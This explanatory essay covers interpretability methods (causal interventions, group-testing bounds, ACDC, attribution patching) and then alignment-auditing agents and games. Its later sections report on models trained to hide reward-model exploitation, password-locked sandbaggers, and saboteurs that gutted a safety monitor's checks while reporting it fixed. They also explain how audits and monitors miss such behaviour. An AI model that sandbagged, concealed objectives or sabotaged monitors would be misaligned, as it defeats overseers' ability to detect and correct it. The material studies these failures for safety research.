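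A language model could also guess the mechanism correctly, especially in a circuit with only two components. Researchers can check that guess against the known answer on a benchmark, but a new circuit has no known answer, so they need another reason to believe the guess, such as the result of a causal test. HYVE's and Claude Code's explanations may therefore not deserve equal trust even though their scores are equal, which makes task accuracy the wrong measure for deciding whether an agent needs to run experiments.

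### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Guessing should be less effective when a circuit has backup components, or components that look important but are not. Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on such a circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta. The circuit adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". The paper that first described the circuit appeared after the reported training cut-offs of the commercial models in the test, so those models are less likely to have memorised it.

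The researchers worked out the role of each of the ten components themselves, using 99 prompts that Llama answers correctly. Eight of the components illustrate the difficulty:

| Component | What observation suggests | Llama's accuracy with the component switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | Attends to A | 19% |
| Layer 15, head 13 | Attends to B | 37% |
| Layer 15, head 3 | Attends to C | 75% |
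| Layer 15, head 31 | Attends mostly to C | 98%, or 41% if layer 15, head 3 is also off |
| Layer 16, head 1 | Attends mostly to C | No drop, but 12% if both other C heads are also off |
| MLP layer 20 | The logit lens puts the answer in the top five for 5% of prompts | 74% |
| MLP layer 29 | The logit lens puts the answer in the top five for 39% of prompts | 100% |
| MLP layer 31 | The logit lens puts the answer in the top five for 57% of prompts | 99% |

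The logit lens is misleading here about which components Llama needs. Layer 31 appears to contain the answer more often than any other MLP layer in the circuit, but Llama hardly needs it. Layer 20 rarely appears to contain the answer, yet switching it off makes Llama answer about a quarter of the prompts incorrectly. The remaining two components are late attention heads, which also have a strong logit-lens signal but are not needed.

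Three human raters graded the descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 had six correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini had one correct, two partly correct and seven wrong, because it often treated the logit-lens signal or a positional pattern as proof that a component mattered. HYVE requires an intervention for every hypothesis, so these mistakes show that requiring a causal test does not guarantee a sound conclusion. Gemini nevertheless had the highest task accuracy on the 84 small circuits, which is another reason to doubt that task accuracy measures the ability to explain components. The human ratings cover only ten components in a single circuit, too few to rank the models.

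The study had no one-pass baseline for this circuit, but one of Claude's investigations shows how a failed test can lead to a better one. Claude first proposed that head 1 in layer 16 was a main route for information about C, and predicted that switching it off would reduce accuracy. When accuracy did not drop, Claude proposed that the head was a backup and switched it off together with the two other heads that carry C. Accuracy fell well below the level with only the other two off, which supported the new hypothesis. HYVE also had an advantage in choosing this experiment because it passes on its conclusions about components it has already explained, whereas the agent built by Haklay and colleagues analyses each component independently.

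A fixed pipeline could also have found the backup by switching off every possible set of three components. That would take 120 experiments for this circuit and 41,664 for the 64 heads in the entity-tracking circuit.

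## Whether causal questions require experiments in sequence

In Llama's addition circuit, Claude identified a backup head because its first prediction about that head failed and the failure suggested a better experiment. Cases like this suggest a general argument for agents that doesn't depend on benchmark scores:

1. An explanation of a model's internals is a claim about causes.
2. Establishing causes requires interventions.
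3. The best next intervention depends on the results of earlier ones.
4. Choosing it takes judgement.

If all four premises hold, interpretability needs an agent, meaning something that intervenes, reads the result and decides what to do next. The first two are mostly right, but they imply nothing about the order of experiments. The third is true only for some problems. The fourth is false whenever someone can list the possible experiments in advance, because ordinary code can then choose among them.

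### Observation and intervention

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

Suppose the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This association shows that researchers can read refusal off the layer. It doesn't show that the layer produces refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both. To find out, researchers overwrite the layer's activations $h$ with chosen values $\tilde h$ and compare

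$$p(\text{refusal} \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \quad \text{with} \quad p(\text{refusal})$$

where $do$ means that the researchers set the value instead of observing it. If the probabilities differ, intervening on this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts. The model may still have other refusal mechanisms, and the effect may disappear on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

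A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse on a specific prompt where a jailbreak worked. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without controlled supervision. For a single prompt, though, a researcher can rerun the model with the change and see whether it refuses.

An explanation can be a prediction rather than a causal claim. For example, detection scoring can test the label "active on texts about bridges" without any intervention. People sometimes read such a label as saying that the feature corresponds to a concept. Joshi and colleagues point out that this stronger claim requires counterfactual evidence, whereas successful predictions on held-out text are only associational evidence. Explanations of circuits, however, are causal claims, since "this head copies the name" describes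 what the head causes.

Causal claims need interventions, but a researcher can plan many interventions before seeing the results of any. For example, they could write down a thousand patching experiments, run them all overnight and read the results the next day.

### Testing a hypothesis someone has already stated

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory. The researcher specifies the algorithm and an alignment, which assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. The researcher then tests the alignment with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the base is the input the model is processing, and the source is the input that supplies the new values.

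Suppose the hypothesis is that a model computes A+B+C by first adding A and B and storing the result at a certain place in layer 10. The base input is "2+3+4=" and the source input is "5+1+9=".

- In the algorithm, replace the base's value of A+B, which is 5, with the source's, which is 6. The answer becomes 6+4=10.
- In the network, copy the activations at the chosen place from the source run into the base run. If the model answers 10, it agrees with the algorithm.

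If that place actually held B+C, the model would answer 2+10=12. If it played no part, the model would still answer 9. The researcher repeats this for many base and source pairs and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs on which network and algorithm give the same answer}}{\text{pairs tested}}$$

Large models rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the realistic aim as approximate abstraction, measured by this proportion.

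None of this requires experiments in sequence. A hundred prompts give 9,900 ordered pairs, and a program can list them all before running any. *Causal Abstraction* also defines recursive interchange interventions, in which a value produced by one intervention is used in the next. These can also be planned in advance, because a program can specify where each value will come from before the value is known.

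A fixed batch of experiments can also compare hypotheses. For example, testing three possible intermediate sums at one place in each of 32 layers covers 96 hypotheses, and the results will show which fits best. But if the model estimates the rough size of the answer in one place and its last digit in another, all 96 may fail, and the results won't reveal the correct hypothesis. The case for running experiments in sequence therefore depends on the need to search for the structure or for a hypothesis worth testing.

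### How many experiments identify a causal graph

The theory of causal discovery has exact results on searching for causal structure. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, first published in 2005, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) study how many experiments it takes to find out which of $N$ variables directly affect which others. In each experiment, the researcher sets some variables to random values, which cuts them off from their usual causes, and observes the rest. They assume that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that the data reveal every dependence without error.

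Randomising X but not Y shows whether X affects Y, but it removes any effect of Y on X, so the experiment can't detect that effect. Each pair of variables therefore needs one experiment that randomises exactly one of them, and another that randomises only the other or neither.

If the researcher can randomise any number of variables at once, $\log_2 N + 1$ experiments are sufficient for $N$ variables and, in the worst case, necessary (rounded down if $N$ is not a power of two). For 1,024 variables, that is 11 experiments. The researcher gives each variable a different ten-digit binary number and, in experiment $i$, randomises the variables whose $i$-th digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises exactly one of the two variables. The eleventh experiment randomises nothing. The researcher can plan all eleven before seeing any results, and no adaptive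 strategy needs fewer in the worst case.

With only one variable per experiment, the number rises to $N-1$, or 1,023. The same researchers proved this in a companion paper, *N-1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (2006), and adaptive strategies can't reduce the worst case here either. If up to $k$ variables are allowed, with $k$ below $N/2$, the bound is

$$\left(\frac{N}{k}-1\right) + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k$$

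which gives 63 experiments for $k = 64$. Combining variables saves far more here than adapting does.

Adapting each experiment to earlier results can help a great deal when researchers already know part of the causal graph. *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) studies a case in which passive observation has revealed which variables are connected, but not the directions of the connections. For example, 1,024 variables might form a row, each connected to its neighbours, with every arrow pointing away from one unknown source. Randomising one variable reveals the direction of its own arrows, and therefore which side the source is on.

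A fixed batch of single-variable experiments has to randomise a variable at one end or the other of each of the 1,023 connections, which takes 512 experiments. An adaptive search halves the stretch left to search with each experiment and needs about ten. With two rounds, the researcher randomises 32 evenly spaced variables to find which stretch between them contains the source, then randomises the variables in that stretch, for a total of about 64 experiments.

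However, this advantage exists only because each experiment randomises a single variable. According to a condition that Choo and Shiragur cite, an experiment reveals the direction of every connection between a randomised variable and one that is not randomised. Randomising every second variable in the row would therefore settle all the directions in one experiment.

These numbers don't carry over directly to a transformer. Earlier layers feed later ones, so the direction of causation between layers is known from the start. Eberhardt and colleagues note that their bounds don't apply when prior knowledge rules out some graphs. Backup heads also break the assumption that the data reveal every dependence. Circuit researchers usually try to find which of the known parts matter for a task.

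### One necessary head among 1,024

An idealised model has 1,024 attention heads, exactly one of which is necessary for some task. A test can switch off any set of heads and check whether the model still does the task. Finding that head by switching heads off one at a time could take more than a thousand tests.

If exactly one of a model's 1,024 attention heads is necessary for a task, an adaptive search can find it in ten experiments. The first experiment switches off 512 heads. If the model then fails the task, the necessary head is among those 512, and if it doesn't, the head is in the other half. Each later experiment halves the remaining candidates in the same way.

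Ten tests fixed in advance work equally well. The heads are numbered from 0 to 1,023 in binary, and test $i$ switches off every head whose $i$-th digit is 1. The task fails exactly when the necessary head is among those switched off, so writing 1 for each failure and 0 for each success gives that head's number in binary. For head 613, the results would be 1001100101. Nine tests would be too few under either method, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible patterns, so running the experiments in sequence doesn't reduce the number needed in this case.

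### Two heads that back each other up

Now suppose that two heads can each do the job alone, so the task fails only when both are off. All 1,024 single ablations show nothing. The number of pairs is

$$\binom{1024}{2} = \frac{1024 \times 1023}{2} = 523{,}776$$

and trying each would be slow. An adaptive search needs at most 20 tests:

1. Number the heads from 1 to 1,024. By halving, find the smallest $m$ for which switching off heads 1 to $m$ makes the task fail. Head $m$ is one of the pair. This takes ten tests.
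2. Keep head $m$ off. Find the smallest $j$ for which also switching off heads 1 to $j$ makes the task fail. Head $j$ is the partner. This takes at most ten more.

That is close to the minimum, since distinguishing 523,776 pairs takes at least 19 yes-or-no results. *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) gives a halving search for the general case, with several hidden sets of more than two members. That search also comes close to the minimum when there are many heads.

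A fixed design can also find the pair. Kupfer and Nisan (2022), in *Finding a Hidden Edge*, describe one that takes $4\log_2 n$ tests, or about 40 here. For each binary digit of the heads' numbers, one test switches off all heads with a 0 in that position and another switches off all heads with a 1. If either test makes the task fail, the two heads in the pair share that digit, and otherwise they differ. Some pairs give the same results, such as heads 5 and 6 (binary 101 and 110) and heads 4 and 7 (100 and 111), so Kupfer and Nisan give every head a second number and run another 20 tests. The two sets of results together identify the pair.

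Random tests do about as well. *Group testing algorithms* (2013) describes designs that include each item in each test independently with some probability $p$. A wrong pair remains possible only if it predicts the same result as the true pair in every test. The hardest to exclude are the 2,044 wrong pairs that share one head with the true pair. Such a pair predicts a different result with probability $2p^2(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 8/27. After 40 tests, the expected number of these pairs still in play is

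$$2044 \times \left(\frac{19}{27}\right)^{40} \approx 0.0016$$

and pairs with no head in common with the true pair add almost nothing. So 40 random tests, all chosen beforehand, find the pair more than 99.8% of the time. Adapting saves about half the tests, which is hardly a reason to need an agent.

The difference is much larger when the number of backup pairs is unknown. The adaptive search still needs only 20 tests to find a pair, because neither step assumes that there is only one. But Kupfer and Nisan show that a fixed design needs all 523,776 tests to guarantee finding one. With any fewer, there is some arrangement of backup pairs for which every group of heads in the design contains either no pair or several, so the results cannot identify any one pair.

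Random fixed designs can avoid this worst case if a small chance of failure is acceptable. The number of tests then grows roughly in proportion to the number of heads, not its square. But this growth rate applies to very large numbers of heads. With the constants in Kupfer and Nisan's proof, the guarantee for 1,024 heads would take about 500 million tests, far more than testing every pair. Typical cases may be easier than the worst one. *Non-Adaptive Learning of Sparse Erdős–Rényi Graphs via Affine Splitting* (2026) notes that fixed designs can get around a worst-case bound on learning a hidden graph if the graph's connections are random.

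A researcher can compromise between a single batch and a full sequence by running a batch, reading all the results and then designing the next batch. The table shows how the number of tests falls as the number of rounds $r$ increases, for $n = 1{,}024$. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Rounds | Directions along a row of variables, $r\,n^{1/r}$ | A backup pair when the number of pairs is unknown, $r\,n^{2/r}$ |
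|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 64 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 30 | 305 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 |

Adding a second round brings most of the saving, and it requires reading results and choosing new experiments only once. *Optimal group testing* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about finding infected people by testing pooled samples, where two stages can achieve the same minimum number of tests as any larger number of stages. Haklay and colleagues' agent averaged 4.5 rounds per component, so if its task resembled these, the rounds after the second would have saved it little. A person could also make the decisions between two or three large batches.

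### Why a real model is harder

Switching off half of a real model's heads would usually wreck the task whether or not the backup pair was among them, partly because heads also do other work, such as keeping track of grammar. If the task fails every time, the test provides no information. The damage also depends on how the heads are switched off. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite the argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages puts the model in a state that no real input would produce. They prefer interchange interventions, which substitute activations from another prompt. If the two prompts differ only in the names, for example, the heads that handle grammar still receive sensible values, and large interventions become less destructive.

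Real circuits also contain many important heads. Suppose 26 of the 1,024 heads were necessary, as many as the IOI circuit contains. If each test switched off a random half of the heads, the chance of missing all 26 would be less than one in 67 million, so the task would almost always fail. Switching off about 27 heads at a time would be more useful, because the task would then fail in roughly half the tests. But real ablations don't give yes-or-no results. They weaken the right answer by varying amounts, and switching off some heads improves performance because those heads reduce the model's preference for it.

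Smaller groups also reduce the benefit of working in sequence. If researchers can safely switch off only 64 heads at a time, each test covers 2,016 pairs, and covering every pair takes at least 260 tests. Every test gives the same result until a group contains both backup heads, so earlier results offer little help in choosing the next group. Most of the tests therefore form a fixed sweep, and the adaptive search begins only after the first failure, when it takes about 12 tests to narrow down the 64 heads.

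### Programs that adapt without an agent

Where the order of experiments does matter, a simple program may be able to choose them. ACDC, the circuit-finding program of Conmy and colleagues, starts with a graph of the whole model, $G$, and works backwards from the output. Write $H$ for what remains of the graph at any point. For each connection, ACDC does the following:

1. Remove the connection temporarily, giving $H_{\text{new}}$. All removed connections carry activations from altered prompts that lack the behaviour under study.
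2. Measure how far the output probabilities are from those of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when they are identical.
3. Remove the connection permanently if

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold set by the user. Otherwise, put it back.

ACDC is adaptive because each removal stays in place for all later tests, but its only decision rule is to compare a number with a threshold.

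The same loop, applied to whole heads, would handle the idealised backup pair well. Removing one head of the pair changes nothing, so the program leaves it out. When it later removes the other, the task fails, so it puts that head back. This takes at most 1,024 tests, far more than 20, but it never switches off half the model in one step and doesn't require anyone to suspect a backup. A single run would give the misleading impression that only one head can do the job, but a second run in the reverse order would keep the other head of the pair. Conmy and colleagues saw the order of testing affect their results in one case.

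On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Human researchers had already found all 68, which covered all five types of component in the published circuit. ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. It tended to miss attention heads that work against the right answer, and its results depended heavily on the choice of metric and altered prompts. On two small models compiled from known programs, it did badly when it replaced activations with those from altered prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. ACDC could not have made that switch itself, because its users choose the method.

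Attribution patching avoids the sequence altogether. A full sweep of activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes prohibitively expensive in the largest models, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Let $a_i$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $a_i'$ its activation on the altered one, and $m$ the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Then

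$$\text{effect of patching component } i \;\approx\; (a_i' - a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Running the model once on each prompt gives the activations. A single backward pass, the calculation used to compute gradients during training, gives all the derivatives. These three passes replace 1,024 patching runs. For example, if a component's activation is 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the altered one, and the derivative is −0.4, the estimated effect is a drop of 1.2 logits (3 × −0.4).

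The estimate can be badly wrong, because the derivative describes the effect of a very small change. If $m$ stays flat until the activation reaches 4 and then drops sharply, the derivative at 2 is zero and the component looks irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of many such false negatives, addressed both in a corrected version called AtP*, and provided a way to bound the probability that some remain. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. A first-order estimate also adds up separate effects, so it can't represent a backup pair, which affects the result only when both heads are off.

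Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching clearly outperformed the other fast approximations they tested. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) makes the stronger claim that it also outperforms an adaptive search. If that holds generally, estimating all the effects at once is often a better way to locate a circuit than searching adaptively, and researchers can use exact experiments to check the components identified by the estimate.

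### When nobody has listed the experiments

All these methods start from a list of the model's components. The 1,024-head example assumes that heads are the right units, and ACDC needs a graph of the model. Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research into three steps. First, researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a way to measure it. Second, they decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads, neurons or heads at particular token positions. Third, they run patching experiments to remove the components that the behaviour doesn't need. ACDC automates only the third step. Researchers often repeat the whole process with different prompts or a finer division, and they still have to work out what each remaining component does.

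The choice of prompts can limit what interventions reveal, however many are run. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, every positive text in the data is about holidays and every negative one is about illness, so no experiment on those texts can show whether a feature represents sentiment or topic. A cheerful text about illness would separate the two, but someone has to think of writing it. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

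The formulas for halving and rounds don't help with this, because nobody can usefully list all possible sentences. The premise about judgement is most plausible here, because a program that compares numbers with a threshold can't invent the cheerful text about illness.

A language model can work in sequence, but it doesn't have to. It could write a thousand varied prompts before seeing any results, and some might separate mood from subject by chance or by foresight. Working in sequence becomes valuable when a result points to a distinction that nobody had considered. Conmy and colleagues describe one such result from ACDC, a program they used to study how GPT-2 small chooses between "he" and "she". It showed that the model relied on some surprising token positions, and people then investigated what those positions were for.

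An agent could also have done that follow-up work if it was able to design a good test, but Khan and colleagues' HYVE agent often failed to design one.

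## Auditing agents that search for hidden objectives

Nobody can list the experiments for an audit in advance, because the auditor doesn't know what is wrong with the target model, or whether anything is. An agent that labels a feature knows which feature to explain and can test its label by measuring activations on new text. Auditors have no comparable test, so they can confirm that a model puts chocolate in omelettes without knowing whether this is a harmless quirk or a symptom of a larger problem.

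In Anthropic's auditing game of March 2025, three of four human teams succeeded. Single agents later succeeded in only 13% of runs, even though audits should suit agents, which can follow up an odd result with an experiment nobody planned.

### Four human teams

The target was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that puts chocolate in omelettes to get higher scores from reward models. Anthropic's researchers had taught it the 52 invented errors through generated documents that looked like ordinary training text, such as blog posts and webinar transcripts. They trained it to hide this behaviour partly by teaching it that reward models penalise a model for admitting what it is doing.

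The four teams knew none of this. Three had access to a sample of the training data. After the teams had done some open-ended investigation, Anthropic told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to name errors in reward models as the cause and list the errors.

Teams began by talking to the model and collecting its many odd replies. They asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of a private note for the model to continue, and it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models.

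The key step was finding the small set of training documents about reward models. After that, a team could read the list of errors in the documents or ask the model for everything it knew about them. All three teams with access to the training data won, and the fourth, which didn't have it, lost. Four teams are too few to rank methods, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance.

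A single researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active autoencoder features until they found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. Anthropic later showed that the documents could be found without the model's activations. An ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found them just as well using the same sentence. But semantic search could not have explained the omelette as the features did, because searching for the recipe returned only other recipes.

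### An agent that sticks to its first idea

In July 2025 Anthropic described three auditing agents. One of them, the investigator, plays the same auditing game as the human teams. It can talk to the target model, search the training data and inspect features in whatever order it chooses. In one run, it used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

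The agent succeeded 13% of the time on the Haiku game under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. Anthropic names fixation on early hypotheses as a main weakness. For example, if the agent first notices that the target flatters people, it may spend the rest of the run collecting more examples of flattery, each of which will seem to confirm that flattery is the answer. The agent still chooses its own experiments and could change course, but the results no longer have much influence on what it investigates.

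Wyatt Boyer's (2025) reading-group summary of the full report, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also lists more mundane weaknesses. The agent often looks at only the first page of a tool's results, so it can miss an important document on the second page, which a human auditor would be less likely to do. It also loses track of its tasks and findings during runs that last three to eight hours.

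Boyer concludes that the agent seems to need either semantic search or the interpretability tools. This is consistent with the auditing game with human teams, where both tools led to the same documents. Both also depend on the training data, since even with the interpretability tools, an auditor interprets a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An outside auditor without that data could be in the same position as the team that lost. The result may not carry over to other targets, since the agent in AuditBench did best with black-box tools.

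According to Boyer, the agent was far less successful when its interpretability tools were trained on data from all three stages of training instead of pretraining alone. An unsigned summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* from the teaching site DAIR.AI similarly reports that autoencoders trained only on pretraining data produced more useful features. But a real auditor wouldn't know which stage of training had caused the problem. Boyer writes that at most 44% of runs identified the root cause. If those were single runs, choosing the right data for the autoencoder helped about as much as anything else Anthropic tried.

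Anthropic also used the same game to develop and test the agent. It took steps to avoid tailoring the agent to the game, but warns that the results may still be unrepresentative.

### Pooling ten reports

Fixation does less damage if different runs fixate on different ideas. Anthropic therefore ran many investigators in parallel and passed their findings to an outer agent, which won 42% of the time. According to Boyer's notes, the outer agent started from ten randomly chosen reports.

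If each run has a 13% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^k$$

If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 50% for five runs and 75% for ten. Independence is a reasonable assumption because every run starts from the same state and has the same target, so the runs differ only by chance. A judge who always recognised a correct report would therefore have succeeded about 75% of the time with ten reports, and would have needed only about four to match the outer agent's 42%. So the outer agent must often have received a correct report and failed to choose it.

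Recognising the answer is difficult because on average only 1.3 of the ten reports are correct. A majority vote would usually fail, especially if several runs had reported the same conspicuous quirk. The outer agent has to notice that one explanation, errors in reward models, also accounts for the quirks in the other reports. The wrong reports can help with this, as each may describe a real symptom.

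Pooling ten runs of three to eight hours each also takes 30 to 80 hours of agent time in total, although the runs can happen simultaneously. By comparison, the best human team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's work to find the crucial documents.

### Agents that build tests and hold conversations

Anthropic's evaluation agent has an easier task because it receives a description of the behaviour to look for, such as excessive self-promotion. It then designs, codes and runs a test for that behaviour. The test succeeds if it can distinguish an ordinary model from one with the behaviour. Anthropic created ten behaviours by writing each one into the target model's system instructions, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

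The agent's tests worked in 88% of runs. Boyer counts seven of the ten behaviours as successes and three as failures: self-promotion, hard-coding tests (writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem) and research sandbagging (deliberately doing research badly). The figures are compatible because the agent could still have succeeded in some runs on those three. If each behaviour had the same number of runs and the agent never failed on the other seven, its success rate on the three would be 60%.

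Letting the agent talk to the target while designing the test helped only a little. Giving the agent an example prompt that brought out the behaviour made its tests worse, according to the DAIR.AI summary because the example narrowed the range of designs the agent considered. This looks like another form of fixation, except that a person supplied the early idea.

The breadth-first red-teaming agent deliberately tries to provoke bad behaviour in a target model, without being given a specific behaviour to look for. It starts from a seed instruction, a short idea for a scenario, and holds a conversation with the target. It can invent tools for the target to use, write the opening of the target's replies, or go back and try a different message. According to Boyer, Anthropic ran each of 255 seed instructions twice, for a total of 510 conversations, and kept the 60 most concerning for each target.

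This agent found seven of the ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read the conversations and decide which ones mattered. In some conversations, the agent got the target model to reveal its system prompt, where Anthropic had written the behaviour. That would not work on a model that had learned the behaviour in training.

Boyer also reports a version of the investigator that looked for the same ten behaviours, with 50 runs on each. It missed hard-coded tests and research sandbagging too. Such behaviour may not show up in easy tasks, because a model that cheats only when it can't solve a problem won't cheat on a simple one. Boyer notes that the red-teaming agent's coding problems were not very hard.

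### People can fail too

A team of people also failed at detecting sandbagging, where a model conceals what it can do, even though they had far more time than the winners of Anthropic's game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes games run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, with FAR.AI and Anthropic. In each game, a red team of three or four people trained five models, two that deliberately underperformed on tests and three harmless ones, and a blue team of similar size had to find the sandbaggers.

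The red team trained the sandbaggers to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers verify that the hidden ability was real. In the final game, it also trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, and gave models distracting habits such as double negatives.

| Stage | Blue team's time | Main methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game, simple models | 40 person-hours | Reading transcripts, trying prompts | Missed one sandbagger |
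| Final game, phase 1 | 160 person-hours | The same, plus probes | 1 of 5 models correct |
| Final game, phase 2 | 80 person-hours | Further training of the models | 2 of 5 models correct |

In phase 1 the blue team missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. Calling all five models harmless would have been right for three of them, though useless as an audit. Transcripts were misleading because a good imitation of a weaker model looks like a weaker model, and because the distracting habits looked suspicious. Probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise something like deception from activations, correctly pointed to one sandbagger. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the team didn't know how far to trust them.

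In phase 2, the team could train the models, and training on a single correct worked answer was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to remove sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it.

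These results come from one blue team and ten models, so they give no reliable success rate. The red team was also trying to win, and accidental sandbagging might be easier to find. Even so, the games can measure how often auditors accuse a harmless model, which Anthropic's game could not. All four of Anthropic's teams and the investigator agent examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the 13% and 42% success rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless one.

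### The audit that Anthropic uses before release

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool. According to Anthropic, an agent tests a target through long conversations with simulated users and tools, and the program then scores and summarises the target's behaviour. Earlier versions of these agents had helped assess Claude 4, and Anthropic reports that AISI used a pre-release version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. By May 2026, Anthropic had used Petri on every Claude model since then, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026).

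A Petri agent chooses each message in a conversation after reading the last reply, but it works from a seed instruction it was given. A full audit consists of many such conversations, and a discovery in one has little chance of changing the plan for the others.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and on two harmless models. One saboteur was trained on examples of blatant sabotage and the other two on subtler examples. None was trained to hide from an audit. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and said the monitor was fixed.

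Using the settings of a real audit, the agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Its summaries and average scores exposed only the blatant saboteur. Bowman, who also reviews these audits before real releases, then had two hours to read the reports and transcripts. He identified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97% chance of being one and each harmless model a less than 50% chance.

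The agent had already found the evidence. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but these warnings disappeared when the program combined thousands of them. Suppose a model has 2,000 transcripts with an average score of 3 for misaligned behaviour, and ten of them show clear sabotage and score 10. The overall average is then

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 1990 \times 3}{2000} = 3.035$$

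which nobody would notice. Sorting the transcripts by score brings the ten to the top, and Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading high-scoring transcripts. A program can do the sorting. Treutlein and colleagues did not test whether a second language model could then have reached his verdict from the same transcripts.

The harmless models made the comparison harder than usual because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. All three saboteurs would have stood out from the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on average scores alone. The test was easy in another respect, since a saboteur that recognised an audit could behave well until it was over. Bowman also missed some evidence. When researchers gave one saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

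An AI assistant can also help people run their own tests more successfully. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 human auditors tried to provoke failures in a generative AI system, and the average share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0% without assistance to 14.2% with it. Thirty auditors did better with assistance, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success with or without it.

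### Making the tests realistic

Models can often tell that a simulated conversation is a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added 70 new scenarios and measures to counter this. Version 3.0, released in May, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately. It came with an add-on called Dish, which runs a test with the system instructions and scaffold that the target has in actual use. Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behaviour in depth, and handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit.

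In August 2026, Anthropic still described evaluations like Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment. Results from model releases give some idea of the gap between the evaluations and real-world behaviour. On Claude Opus 4, the red-teaming agent brought out a tendency to drift into spiritual language, which Anthropic described in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release. According to the DAIR.AI summary, the agents found ways past safety training in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, including one that amplified a feature for misinformation. But Boyer says the investigator did not find subtler behaviour such as blackmail.

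### From transcripts to a judgement about risk

People still decide whether a finding should delay a release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for considering it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and an examination of how the current models were trained. Anthropic lists models' undetected awareness of being tested among the limitations. Claude also reviewed the risk assessment, and the review has its own section.

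Some language models used in audits don't work as agents. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model checked for sandbagging or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, according to the system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Mowshowitz objects that this approach relies on a sandbagging model mentioning the sandbagging at least sometimes in its visible reasoning. The sample could also miss rare mentions. If one transcript in a thousand contained one, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one.

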